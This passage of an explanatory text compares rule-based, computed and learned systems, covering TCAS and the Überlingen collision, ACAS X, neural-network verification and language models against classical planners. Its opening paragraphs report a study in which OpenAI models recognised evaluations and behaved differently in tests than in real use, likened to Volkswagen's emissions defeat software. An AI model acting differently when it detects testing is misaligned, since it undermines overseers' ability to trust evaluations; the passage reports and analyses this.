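Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models heed warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

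The explanation may be how the models interpreted the test. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only roughly, and six models are a small sample. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

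Hand-written programs can also behave differently in tests than in use, as the deadlock on Deep Space 1 showed. Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, but people had written it to do so, and investigators could find the instructions in the code. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone programming it to.

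### What nobody has to write down

Despite these failures, learned systems do many things that hand-written ones never did well. For instance, nobody has written reliable rules for what an early tumour looks like on an X-ray. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without a learned system that helped radiologists read the images. Results published in 2025 showed that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with it. A 2026 follow-up found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings with the system and 1.76 without it, which is good evidence that the system did not cause radiologists to miss dangerous tumours more often.

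A randomised trial like this also guards against the kind of mistake in the pneumonia records. It compares how similar patients fare when doctors do and don't use the system, instead of testing whether the system can predict the results of earlier treatment.

Learned systems can also work with descriptions in ordinary language, whereas MYCIN depended on a fixed vocabulary. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system in which language models asked questions, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. Its best version correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of the cases, but they had to work without the colleagues, reference books and online searches that most would have used in practice. The cases were much harder than a doctor's usual work, and none of the patients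 were healthy, so the study could not show how often the system would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

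## Aircraft collision avoidance by rules, by computation and by neural network

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems from hand-written rules, from a table computed with a model of flight, and from neural networks that reproduce such a table. All three kinds of system perform almost the same task, so their errors are easier to compare than those of a pneumonia model and a spacecraft planner.

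Aircraft collision avoidance systems are a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. The US Congress made one of them, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Regulators now require it on large airliners worldwide.

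### Rules about time

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau:

τ = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 12 km apart and closing at 400 m/s have a tau, or time left, of 30 seconds. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet on TCAS II, between 20,000 and 42,000 feet (about 6 to 13 km), where airliners cruise, the system announces "traffic, traffic" when tau falls below 48 seconds and tells the pilots to climb or descend when it falls below 35. The thresholds are shorter close to the ground. For either alert, the aircraft must also be near each other in altitude, or about to be.

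This rule fails when two aircraft approach each other slowly. If they are 1 km apart and closing at 10 m/s, tau is 100 seconds and TCAS would do nothing, even though a slight turn could bring them together almost at once. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, about 2 km at cruising altitude, within which TCAS acts regardless of closing speed.

To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS calculates the result of each. It assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, accelerates vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity, and then holds a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If both aircraft are level at the same altitude and 35 seconds apart, the aircraft stays level for the first 5 seconds, moves 40 feet vertically during about 3 seconds of acceleration, and moves about 670 feet in the remaining 27 seconds. The vertical separation is then about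 710 feet, which exceeds the TCAS target of 600 feet at this altitude. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

In safety studies reported by the FAA, TCAS prevented more than 90% of near collisions but caused a few new ones. Its rules therefore work well overall, but they treat the future as certain, assuming that aircraft will continue in straight lines and pilots will follow instructions.

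### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had working TCAS units. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) published the official account as *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

A single controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance staff had switched off the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines, and the controller was busy with a delayed Airbus. The Boeing and the Tupolev were at the same altitude, on paths that crossed at right angles.

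| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear it |
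| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

TCAS gave its first instructions when the aircraft were 13.2 km apart and closing at about 365 m/s, or about 36 seconds apart at that speed, so the timing rule had worked as designed.

According to the BFU, the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required distance, but it would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Together, the two sets of instructions led both aircraft to descend. The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction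 was to climb.

The BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent contrary to TCAS instructions as the immediate causes. It listed understaffing at night and incomplete, partly contradictory international rules on TCAS among the deeper causes. It recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, and international procedures now require this.

### The instruction that TCAS did not reverse

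The accident also exposed a weakness in the TCAS rules themselves. The installed version, 7.0, could reverse an instruction when the other aircraft did the opposite of what it should. Here it could have told the Boeing to climb. But it would do so only if several conditions held:

- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first instruction, and at least 4 remained
- the new direction promised more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet
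- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at similar speeds and stayed within about 100 feet of each other, so the conditions for a reversal were never met. The designers had included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS.

Engineers had already developed a correction to the reversal rules, called CP 112, before the accident. When Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reran the encounter with CP 112, TCAS did reverse its instruction, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. In a letter to FlightGlobal, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin wrote that it was hard to imagine a better case for a reversal. The BFU does not list the reversal rules among the causes, presumably because they worked as specified. Its list fairly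 describes what went wrong that night, but it leaves out that a better specification could have prevented the collision.

EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that CP 112 also fell short, because it could improve only half of the cases in one important class. When two TCAS units coordinate, the one with the lower identification number controls the choice of direction, so the correction could fail if the wrong aircraft had the lower number. A revised proposal followed.

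Version 7.1, approved in 2008, detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending with little height between them, and can then reverse the instruction. It also replaces "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old phrase always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some had done the opposite.

### States, actions, probabilities and costs

Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that correcting such rules one situation at a time does not make them robust in general. Their laboratory at MIT helped the FAA develop a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers describe how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a program computes the advice from that description, so the designers do not write rules for when to climb.

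The description is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- A state s, such as the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time to closest approach.
- An action a, such as advising a climb, advising a descent or staying silent.
- A transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- A cost C(s, a), which is very large for a near collision and small for disturbing the pilots.

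The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Because more than one state might come next, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough. The solution has to be a policy, which gives an action for every possible next state.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The sum covers every possible next state s′. The best action minimizes its own cost plus the expected cost of everything after it. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards, starting from the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known.

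An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The height difference is measured in blocks, with 0 for the same altitude. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each piece of advice carries a penalty of 100. Without advice, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.6 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.2 each. After advice to climb, it rises one block with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1, and stays where it is with probability 0.1 because the pilot reacts too late. Advice to descend works the same way in the other direction.

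One step before the possible collision, the expected costs are:

| Block | No advice | Climb | Descend | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 above | 200 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 2 above | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

For example, climbing from block 0 carries a penalty of 100 for the advice plus 0.1 × 1,000 for the remaining risk. One block below mirrors one block above, so its lowest penalty is also 100.

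Now go back one more step, with the aircraft again in block 0:

- No advice: 0.6 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 160
- Climb: 100 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 200

The program therefore waits. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can help to see which one ends up higher before choosing whether to climb or descend.

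But in this example waiting leads to a collision 6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for climbing at once. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the totals become 700 for waiting and 290 for climbing, and the advice changes to climbing. The calculation is correct in both cases, but if the designers set the penalty for a collision too low relative to that for a false alarm, they have made a goal error that more computation will not correct.

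### What the model contains

The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe has up to 10 million states. An encounter could unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe, but working backwards covers all of them in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 MB. Once a second, a program on board estimates the current state from the sensors, allows for their uncertainty, and looks up the advice in the table.

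The table reflects the model's assumptions. In the simplified version, pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond, so the program gives no advice in the last 5 seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier computed versions relied on pilots responding in a fixed way, and that safety can suffer when they don't. The model for ACAS X instead assigns probabilities to many different delays. This is a better response to Überlingen than adding another exception, because it also covers slow or disobedient pilots in encounters that nobody has seen yet.

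ACAS X is an example of planning under uncertainty. Like a classical planner, it derives its advice from a model, but its model contains probabilities. Nobody fitted the table to examples of good advice, so MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, is misleading about the table when it describes the method as machine learning. The team did use data to refine the logic, though. Over six rounds, it tested versions of the table on radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters and on simulated ones from a statistical model of US airspace, then adjusted the logic when experts disliked the results.

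In these simulations, for every 1,000 near collisions that would have happened without any system, about 90 remained with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. ACAS X also gave about 40 per cent fewer alerts overall, with large differences between situations:

| Encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft meant to pass 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft meant to pass 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 |
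| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Fewer alerts also matter for safety, because pilots may stop trusting a system that often interrupts normal flights. ACAS X did worse on parallel runways because its model did not explicitly include them. This error in the domain model was easy to find because the team had a separate set of parallel approaches to test. The safety figures are less certain because they depend partly on simulated pilots and aircraft. A wrong assumption about how people fly could affect both the table and the simulation used to test it.

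### A proof about moving aircraft

A proof can cover all encounters under stated assumptions, whereas simulations test only a sample. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the situations in which a given piece of advice is safe and used a theorem prover to check the result. The system is "hybrid" because it combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as new advice.

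Suppose your aircraft is level, another is level 200 feet above it, and you receive advice to climb. Engineers count it as a near collision if two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so you are in danger when you have climbed between 100 and 300 feet. With the pilot response that TCAS assumes, a 5-second reaction and a climb of 25 feet per second, that is from about 10.5 to 18.5 seconds after the advice. The advice is unsafe if the aircraft meet during that time. If they meet earlier, you pass below the other aircraft, and if they meet later, you pass above it.

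A formula like this covers every moment, including those between test points. Engineers can also use it as an independent check on the computed table, by testing whether the advice for a state lies inside the safe region. When Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with the version of ACAS X then in development, they found states where the system gave advice that the theorem did not support.

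Some such conflicts are to be expected, because a program that minimises the average penalty will allow a small risk of collision to avoid many needless alerts. A conflict does not necessarily lead to a collision, since ACAS X recalculates its advice every second and may still correct it. Engineers can nevertheless use the conflicts to identify exactly which entries to examine. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) complements this approach by applying formal methods to the probabilities themselves, not only to whether a collision is possible.

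The proof depends on its own domain model, so a proof that assumes the other aircraft holds a steady course no longer applies if that aircraft turns or starts to descend. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting how the other aircraft may move. They instead treat the encounter as a game against the other aircraft and prove conditions under which the pilot's own aircraft always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This result is stronger, but it shows only that such a manoeuvre exists, and the pilot benefits only if the system recommends one.

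### Compressing the table

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also advise turns. Its table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for the certified computers on an aircraft. Researchers building a prototype therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The networks took up less than 3 MB.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and a range of times until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs (the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds) and returns a score for each of five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Training had an unusual advantage because the table supplied the desired output for each of its entries, but the networks could still generalise wrongly between entries.

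Each network has 300 hidden units that compute max(0, x), a function known as ReLU. A unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, in which case it passes its input along unchanged. A network with just two such units shows how one can prove something about all inputs:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Three cases cover every value of x and show that y never exceeds 1. If x is below 0, both units are off and y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and y equals x. If x is above 1, both are on and y is x − (x − 1) = 1.

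With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90, too many to check in turn. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a program of the same name that avoids most of them. Like the SAT solvers that can find plans, it looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, in this case an input for which the network breaks a stated requirement:

1. Write the network's weighted sums as linear equations, and add the range of inputs and the forbidden output.
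2. Solve these while temporarily letting the input and output of each ReLU unit disagree.
3. Repair the disagreements one at a time.
4. If a unit keeps causing trouble, try its on and off cases separately.

Any consistent values the program finds are a counterexample, and if it exhausts every case without finding any, no counterexample exists. *DeepSafe* (2017), a paper on a related method, describes Reluplex as sound and complete. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that splitting into cases quickly makes the work grow exponentially, and that Reluplex could check networks about ten times larger than before because it postponed the splits.

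Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, none of the 42 networks they checked would recommend doing nothing. Another requirement was that a network never rate "no action" as the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Nearly all of the networks they checked violated it for some input. The program also found a case in which a network switched to different advice when it should have either kept advising a weak left turn or cancelled that advice. It ran out of time on some other checks.

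These results concern single pieces of advice, but whether aircraft collide depends on a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the prototype networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. A network can therefore satisfy many sensible requirements and still fail to prevent a collision.

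### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Checking the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. They are a standard test in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs, where the leading entries can settle nearly all of the ACAS Xu questions in under two minutes each. The program α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's output for a range of inputs, and splits the range only where these limits are too loose to decide the question.

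*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, a different kind that is common in image recognition. But the networks in the competition are far smaller than today's large language models. Using these programs also means expressing the requirement as ranges of inputs and outputs. That is natural for distances and speeds, but nobody knows how to write "does not mislead the user" in this form.

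A completed proof can still fail if it ignores how computers round numbers. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited tiny rounding errors to construct inputs that violated requirements a supposedly exact verifier had confirmed. This is a fault in the verifier's implementation, and programs that verify hand-written systems could have it too.

### Finding a wrong assumption

Suppose the designers of each system assumed that pilots always obey its instructions. In TCAS, the assumption affects particular rules, so investigators could replay the Überlingen encounter and identify the conditions that prevented TCAS from reversing its instructions. Fixing those conditions was slow because a change that helps in one encounter can cause harm in another.

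In ACAS X the assumption would be a probability of 1 in the model. An engineer who knows to look for it can find it there, change it and recompute the table in minutes. Someone who has only the table, with its millions of entries, would have to infer the assumption from the advice. A network trained on that table would reproduce the mistake, but no single number in it would represent obedience. Its developers would have to correct the model, recompute the table, retrain the network and repeat the proofs.

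| Design | Errors it allows | How people can find them |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS rules | Wrong assumptions about pilots; exceptions that interact badly | Replay an encounter and read the conditions that applied |
| ACAS X table | Missing situations and wrong probabilities in the model; badly chosen costs | Read the model and costs; test separate scenarios; compare the advice with proven safe regions |
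| ACAS Xu networks | Every error in the table, plus generalisation errors between its entries | Compare with the table; search for inputs that break a stated requirement |

The neural networks are therefore the hardest of the three to understand by reading, but their small size makes them unusually suitable for exact checking. Katz and colleagues could check the ACAS Xu networks because people had already worked out what good advice looks like. Without the table and the geometry behind it, the researchers would have had far less to check the networks against.

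## Language models against classical planners

Language models are also learned systems, but they are not designed for a single task such as avoiding collisions. They can read a planning problem in PDDL and write a plan, so researchers can test them on the same problems as classical planners and check both sets of answers with the same program.

From 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested language models' planning with a collection of tests called PlanBench. Its block-stacking problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, yet GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, solved only about a third of them. The researchers then disguised the problems by changing the names, so that picking up a block became "attack" and "block A is on block B" became "A craves B". The preconditions and effects stayed the same, so a classical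 planner, which uses names only as labels, would find the same plans. GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems, which suggested that it had relied more on familiar text about stacking blocks than on what each action did.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did better. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

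### 360 new problems

Planning researchers have compared their programs at the International Planning Competition since 1998. The organisers give every planner the same problems and the same limits on time and memory. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new problems for each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. Some of the problems had up to 477 blocks or needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

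Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The three classical planners, LAMA, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline whose first version dates from 2008, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition. The validator VAL checked the plans. The study first appeared in November 2025, and its 2026 version includes newer models.

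| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
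| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

The planner DecStar solved 227 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more than the planner Scorpion Maidu, so the finding that language models cannot plan no longer holds. Gemini's lead is less certain, because it is small, the model had one attempt at each problem, and the planners might have solved more with more time. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what language models can do now.

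The differences between domains are larger than the differences in the totals. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts and can pick up spanners on the way, each of which tightens only one nut. As in the delivery problem, many planners estimate distances by ignoring that actions can make facts false. Their estimate therefore treats a spanner as still usable after it has tightened a nut, which gives the planner no reason to pick up a second one, and the worker can't go back for more after reaching the gate. A person who understood the situation would pick up every spanner along the way. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 45 problems.

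In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. Ignoring deleted facts does little harm there because the passengers barely interfere with each other, and all three planners solved every problem. The plans can be very long, though, and a language model has to write every step correctly. A model that averages one mistake per 1,000 steps would complete a 1,400-step plan without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planners in Blocksworld, where plans are also long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers from the bottom, a method that is easy to continue for hundreds of steps. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to share the work, Gemini solved only about half as many problems as LAMA.

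When names were replaced with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, for instance Sokoban from the pattern of pushing things around a grid, so it may have remembered similar problems from its training. However, recognition does not seem to explain its success, because it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the domains it never recognised.

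Other models still depend heavily on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the facts in small block-stacking problems, all solvable within 12 steps. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The model never declined to answer, but its plans contained more and more malformed or impossible actions.

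### What a planner still guarantees

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu on 126. A planner that runs out of time returns nothing, whereas a language model can return a long, tidy plan with an impossible step in the middle. Users therefore need a validator, or another way to find that step, before anything carries out the plan.

VAL, a plan validator that Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003, simulates a plan from the starting state, so it can check 1,000 steps in a single pass, however hard the plan was to find. VAL could itself contain bugs, so in 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich wrote another validator and proved it correct with a theorem prover.

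A validator cannot tell whether a shorter plan exists, and Corrêa and colleagues know of no way to guarantee shortest plans when a language model writes them directly. A validator also cannot show that a problem has no solution, which a complete planner can do given enough time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that smaller models are particularly weak at this kind of judgement. They put 1,040 questions about planning problems to models with up to 27 billion parameters. Among these, larger models and models that reasoned for longer were better at telling whether an action was possible and what it would change, but they improved much less at telling whether a state could be reached at all. The strongest models are far larger and may not have this weakness.

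Language models also need much more computing power. The planners ran on one processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds, if they solved it at all. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

Sending easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a planner, or the reverse, could save money. Debnath and colleagues tried to rank problems by the length of their shortest plans. An estimate that ignores the facts that actions delete achieved a correlation of 0.93, while a learned predictor they had designed for the purpose reached only 0.40. But the length of the shortest plan was not enough to predict when the language model would fail, partly because its success also depended on the names used in the problem.

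### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing it on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten discs, even when the prompt explained the method. As the towers neared that size, the models also began to reason less. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down completely beyond a certain complexity.

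Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test had required the models to write out every move. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, more than the models could fit into an answer, so they would have failed even if they had understood the puzzle perfectly. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they wrote it correctly. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and Apple had counted the models as failing them.

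The limit on length does not explain every failure. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2025 and let the models solve the tower in stages. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, which take only 255 moves, although they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the test was limited to solvable puzzles. In November 2025 a team at Cognizant used a small language model to solve a 20-disc tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The team explained the method in the prompt, had each call to the model produce a single move, and chose each move by a vote across repeated calls.

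These results suggest that the models knew the method but could not carry it out reliably for hundreds of steps in one go. Apple's conclusion about reasoning was therefore too strong, but the failure still matters for any system that acts on the answer, since a single wrong move can spoil a plan. A classical planner can easily solve towers of this size, because ten discs allow only 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements and breadth-first search can examine them all.

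### Seven moves with a robot arm

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm on the same puzzle, with blocks instead of discs. One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks.

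The other system used a classical planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out. It had only 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of them a complete game, and learned both its movements and its PDDL model from these. The researchers also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan one step at a time. Each system had 50 attempts at each task:

| Task | Planner with learned movements | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
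|---|---|---|---|
| A single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the planner-based system took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules of energy. Training π0 alone took over 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules.

The success rates for single moves almost predict the results with three blocks. A robot that completes one move 87 per cent of the time should complete seven in a row 38 per cent of the time (0.87^7), and π0 managed 34 per cent. The same calculation gives 93 per cent for the planner-based system and 3 per cent for π0 with a correct plan. So the difference with three blocks comes mostly from clumsy movements rather than bad planning, and Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to movement errors.

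With four blocks, the calculation predicts a 12 per cent success rate for π0 alone, but the model never succeeded. Both versions of π0 seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks, which begin by taking the top block to the wrong place for four. The version with a correct plan did this even though its instructions named the right place. π0 failed to generalise from three blocks to four, whereas the planner could work out the longer solution from the same rules.

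Marcus wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the study "very much vindicates" Apple's paper. The study supports that paper only weakly, because Apple tested models that reason in text, while π0 produces movements. The Tufts team did test GPT-5 as a planner by showing it pictures of the start and the goal. Of its 50 plans, 84 per cent were the shortest possible and 16 per cent were invalid. The study is better evidence that explicit rules help a robot apply what it has learned to a longer task, although it covers only one puzzle and one vision-language-action model.

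### When a model writes the planning problem

Language models can read a task description written in ordinary language, which classical planners cannot. One way to combine them is to have a language model translate the description into PDDL and have a planner search for a plan.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a language model writes the PDDL files, runs a syntax checker and a planner, and revises the files when something goes wrong. Another model call, which doesn't see the PDDL, compares the resulting plan with the original description and looks for steps that make no sense. On 106 problems from four domains, 89.6 per cent of the final plans worked, compared with at most 74.5 per cent when models wrote the plans directly.

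A mistake in the translation can produce a valid plan for the wrong problem. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, the paper behind the Tufts system, print a rule for moving a disc in the Tower of Hanoi. Nothing may lie on top of the disc or on its destination, and the destination must be larger than the disc. (Pegs count as larger than every disc.) Suppose a language model leaves out the condition about size. For three discs on the left peg, the planner can then return this plan:

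1. Move the small disc to the middle peg.
2. Move the medium disc onto the small one.
3. Move the large disc to the right peg.
4. Move the medium disc onto the large one.
5. Move the small disc onto the medium one.

The PDDL files allow every action, and the tower ends up on the right peg, so VAL accepts the plan. But step 2 breaks the rules of the puzzle. The correct plan takes seven moves. The faulty one is shorter, as with the missing effect in the delivery model, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose it. If the model had included the condition but swapped the disc and its destination, no disc could move to an empty peg. The planner would then report that no plan exists, and somebody would probably look for the mistake.

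Laule and colleagues describe a similar error in a problem with coloured rings on pegs, where plans often moved a ring that was still underneath another. Their extra check can catch this error because it uses the original description instead of the faulty PDDL, but a language model performs the check and may miss the error too. The researchers measured success by running the plans in a simulator with the correct rules. Someone with a new task usually has no such simulator, and anyone who had one would already have most of a domain model.

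A model can also mistranslate the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six language models to translate goals that video game testers had written in informal language. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated 96 per cent correctly. A planner will plan for a mistranslated goal as thoroughly as for a correct one, so the mistranslation becomes a goal error.

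The model can also write the rules in another language. In Xu, Yang and colleagues' *TESS* (2026), the model writes a short Python function for each kind of household action, such as opening or grabbing something, and A* searches for a plan. In simulated homes, TESS completed 85 per cent of familiar kinds of tasks, about ten percentage points more than the best comparable method without such a search. Both completed about 75 per cent of new kinds of tasks.

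### When a model writes the heuristic

Letting a language model write the heuristic is safer, because the planner still applies the actions according to the PDDL files. A bad heuristic can waste time or lead to a longer plan than necessary, but it cannot make the planner use an action that those files don't allow.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had a language model write several heuristics in Python for each domain, then kept the one that did best on practice problems. A simple planner solved 373 of 720 new problems with these heuristics and 243 with a standard one. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used language models to produce heuristics that work in any domain. These solved more of the 2023 competition problems than the best hand-made ones, and in less time.

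A heuristic must never overestimate the number of steps left to the goal if the planner is to guarantee shortest plans. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) ensure this in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* by having a language model write programs that only choose which parts of a problem to keep. The shortest plan for the simplified problem is never longer than the shortest plan for the full one, so even a poor choice of parts can't produce an overestimate.

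*LeanPlan* instead accepts any formula that comes with a proof. For the lift in Miconic, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote

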